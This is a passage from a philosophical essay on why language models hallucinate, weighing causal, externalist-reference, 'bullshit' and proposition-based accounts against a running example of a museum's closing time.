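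A model that had firmly learnt a wrong closing time from a mistaken page would also keep its plan, just as models tend to repeat associated hallucinations when asked again, so this difference does not depend on knowledge as such. Knowledge has an advantage over a firmly learnt falsehood only when later steps bring the model into contact with the facts, for example through a notice on the museum's door that contradicts the wrong time and confirms the right one. When a model gives a single answer to a single question, it has no such contact, and its internal states and the text explain the answer without any mention of whether it knows.

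### When the causal argument applies to a model

None of these arguments about perception was designed for language models, and applying them does not require that models have experiences. The question is whether two answers can be of different kinds when they have the same immediate causes. That depends on which answers one compares:

| Pair of answers | Same tokens and weights? | Does the causal argument apply? |
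|---|---|---|
| With a leaflet in the context, and without one | No | No |
| From a model that learnt the museum's hours, and one that did not | No | No |
| About a real museum and an invented one, from identical leaflets | Yes | Yes |
| From one leaflet, before and after the museum changes its hours | Yes | Yes |

In the first two pairs, the first premise is false. Both answers may be "5 p.m.", but their immediate causes differ, so the argument gives no reason to expect the same kind of process. Explaining the difference doesn't require disjunctivism either. A researcher can find it by ordinary means, such as blocking attention to the leaflet or changing the museum's name.

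For the third pair, suppose a novelist writes a leaflet for an imaginary museum, and by coincidence it matches a real museum's leaflet word for word. A model that has learnt nothing about either museum is given each leaflet in turn, with the same question. The first premise is true of this pair. In people, a hallucination with exactly the same brain activity as a perception is a thought experiment, but anyone can produce the equivalent in a model by running the same program twice on the same text.

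The second premise is also true if it concerns only the calculation. The same tokens and weights give the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. A disjunctivist could still argue that the two answers differ, as genuine and counterfeit banknotes do, because only one concerns a real museum. On Tye's account, both answers would have the same structure and attribute the same closing time, but only one would have an object in its slot.

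Even so, this difference does not help to explain why the model answered "5 p.m." The text and the weights screen off the museum:

P("5 p.m." | tokens, weights and a real museum) = P("5 p.m." | tokens and weights)

The real museum can still explain why its leaflet exists, just as Bigfoot could explain one hiker's belief but not the other's. Once the leaflet is in the context, the museum has no further effect on the answer.

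Martin's reply about the unattended bag suggests another role for the real cases. People who fine-tune models probably reward answers that follow reliable documents. If so, accurate leaflets help explain why a model follows any leaflet, including one for an imaginary museum. The analogy is weaker for pretraining. Copying a name from an earlier page helps a model predict the next words in both novels and news reports, so it would learn to copy even if it were trained only on fiction.

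How much the causal argument proves also depends on what counts as the immediate cause. A model that has learnt the museum's hours might give "5" the same probability with the leaflet as without it. The two cases then have the same immediate cause if that means only the final set of probabilities, but different ones if it includes the tokens and the earlier layers. An explanation that started from the final probabilities would not distinguish reading from recall, which is the difference a researcher wants to find.

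### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Comparing a real museum with an invented one assumes that a model's words can be about a museum. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this possibility against the common objection that a model trained only on text has never seen or touched an apple, so its word "apple" is just a shape with no connection to apples.

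They describe ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail is not about anyone. Suppose instead that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. All he knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a short article that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke's false message is still about Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano fits Gödel better.

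Luke therefore refers to Peano without having met him or having any accurate description of him. On the externalist account of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word's reference depends on its history. People once used "Peano" for a particular man, others picked up the name from them, and the chain eventually reached Luke. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because the word refers to whatever tree experts use it for.

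Language models learn from text with the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that isolation from the world is not by itself a reason to deny that a model's words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the required sense, and whether it must intend to use words as that community does. Requiring a sophisticated intention would be too strict, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference. Even if models do not belong to the community, their words may refer for another reason. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Lederman and Mahowald's proposal that a model's words refer because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible.

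In *What Large Language Models Know*, Alvarado (2024) takes the opposite view. Models represent words by the other words that appear near them in text, an approach linguists call the distributional hypothesis. Alvarado argues that because this approach leaves out reference, even a model's true sentences are true only by accident, and its errors follow directly from its design.

The externalist examples weaken the first part of this argument. How a model represents "Peano" does not settle what the word refers to, just as Luke's mistaken belief does not. The claim about accident is also too broad. If the museum's leaflet had listed four o'clock, a model reading it would probably have answered "4 p.m.", and the museum's real hours normally determine what the leaflet lists. A lucky guess has no such connection to the real hours. Alvarado could reply that a dependable connection is not enough,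 because the model has no justification for its answer. That would count against saying that the model knows the closing time, but it would not make the leaflet answer an accident.

### Names that belong to nothing

If a name's history determines what it refers to, a fabricated answer can either say something false about a real person or refer to no one. When Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, its answer was false about a real researcher, much like Luke's message. When researchers boosted a feature in Gemma, the model invented facts about a basketball player called Wilson Brown, but there was no such player. The name's history leads back to the people who wrote the question. Philosophers disagree about whether statements about people who don't exist are false or neither true nor false.

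A model can also make up a name, for instance when it invents a citation. Suppose the invented author and title happen to match a real article that appears nowhere in the training data. On the externalist account, the model probably has not referred to that article, for the same reason that the ants did not refer to Peano. A reader who finds the article will count the citation as correct, although no history connects it to the article.

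An absent referent matters less for the mechanism than one might expect, because the mechanism depends on whether the model is familiar with the name, not whether the referent exists. Claude did not recognise the name of Josh Batson, a real researcher, whereas a famous fictional detective is as familiar to a model as many real people. Models may separate real names from invented ones quite well in tests, but this is presumably because real names are more common in their training text. A missing referent does change which questions an explanation can answer. If the Fenwick Museum closes at four and a model answers "5 p.m.", one can ask why it gave the wrong time rather than the right one. If the museum has never existed, in fiction or otherwise, there is no right time to compare with the answer. One can still ask why the model answered five rather than six, and why it gave any time instead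 of questioning whether the museum exists. The second question concerns the mechanism for declining to answer. The same interventions are useful whether or not the referent exists.

### Treating all output as indifferent to truth

Some philosophers think that even this gives too much importance to the difference between right and wrong answers. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American) that the word "hallucination" is misleading because it implies that a normally reliable process has failed. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, something has gone wrong with his vision, which usually represents the world well. A chatbot, they argue, produces text that sounds human without ever trying to represent the world, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

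"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues for the term "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who says what he believes to be false. On this view a chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is true, so the same account covers every answer it gives.

They are right that the design has no component that compares an answer with the world, but they also claim that there is little reason to connect the output with any internal representation. The experiments on recall and reading give good reason to connect them, because answers change when researchers disturb the internal states that carry the relevant information. The experiments on declining do too, because a model's answer depended partly on whether it recognised the subject.

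Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that these internal states only help a model to produce convincing text. Familiarity does not guarantee truth, as Claude's answer about Karpathy shows, and training a model to decline does not make it care about being right. But this reply concerns the output's purpose, if it has one, not its source. A politician who does not care about the truth may read one figure from an accurate briefing and make up the next. Both statements would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but only the first depends on the briefing. Indifference to truth is therefore compatible with different answers having different causes.

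### Whether models represent propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, gives a different reason for treating all output alike. A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and it can be true or false. Mácha argues that models represent the meanings of tokens but have no proper representation of propositions, so they have nothing that could be true or false, and every answer comes from the same statistical mechanism. This differs from the bullshit account because Frankfurt's bullshitter understands what truth is and ignores it, while Mácha holds that a model has no concept of truth.

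Much depends on his definition. For Mácha, a model represents a proposition only if it has a separate unit that meets three conditions:

- The unit has a definite truth value, or a probability of being true.
- One can find and change the unit without changing others.
- Training or design links the unit to a state of affairs that can be checked, or to a reliable substitute such as a curated database.

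Current models most clearly fall short on the second condition. Mácha cites an experiment by De Cao and colleagues in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If each fact had its own unit, correcting one should not have damaged the other. He proposes building models in which basic facts have independent directions in the vector space, an idea he takes from the logical atomism of Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein. He presents this as a research programme rather than a tested design.

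Mácha acknowledges that researchers have found directions related to truth, and features that change a model's output when someone intervenes on them. He also allows that models represent simple propositions, but says each is spread across a vast number of vectors. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should count as a representation. By Harding's three requirements, a pattern can represent the closing time on a leaflet if it carries that information, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. The pattern doesn't have to be separate from all others to meet these requirements.

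David Chalmers is more optimistic than Mácha that researchers can interpret models as representing propositions and having attitudes such as belief towards them. He notes that people also give many wrong answers, yet we do not conclude that they have no beliefs. Mácha replies that people who make mistakes still have mostly true beliefs that they can justify, while the errors of language models are too widespread for us to interpret the models as having beliefs. The claim about errors is hard to accept for the best current models, which answer most of the difficult questions on AA-Omniscience correctly. Mácha's point about justification is stronger, since a model may answer correctly without being able to give the real source of its answer.

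The lack of separate propositions also fails to explain why a model gets one answer right and makes up another. It is part of the causal history of both answers, so it does not meet Lipton's standard for contrastive explanations. Mácha claims only that representing propositions is necessary for avoiding hallucination, not that it is sufficient. A model that had perfectly recorded every fact it had learnt could still make up the opening hours of a museum it had learnt nothing about.

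Mácha would probably answer that he is explaining why language models are prone to making things up. This means comparing them with a system that stores each fact separately and can report that a record is missing, and the format of a model's knowledge may well be part of the explanation. But the format is the same when Claude correctly names Michael Jordan's sport and when it credits Karpathy with someone else's paper. The explanation for why one answer was right and the other wrong has to come from what the model had learnt about each man and how it used that knowledge.
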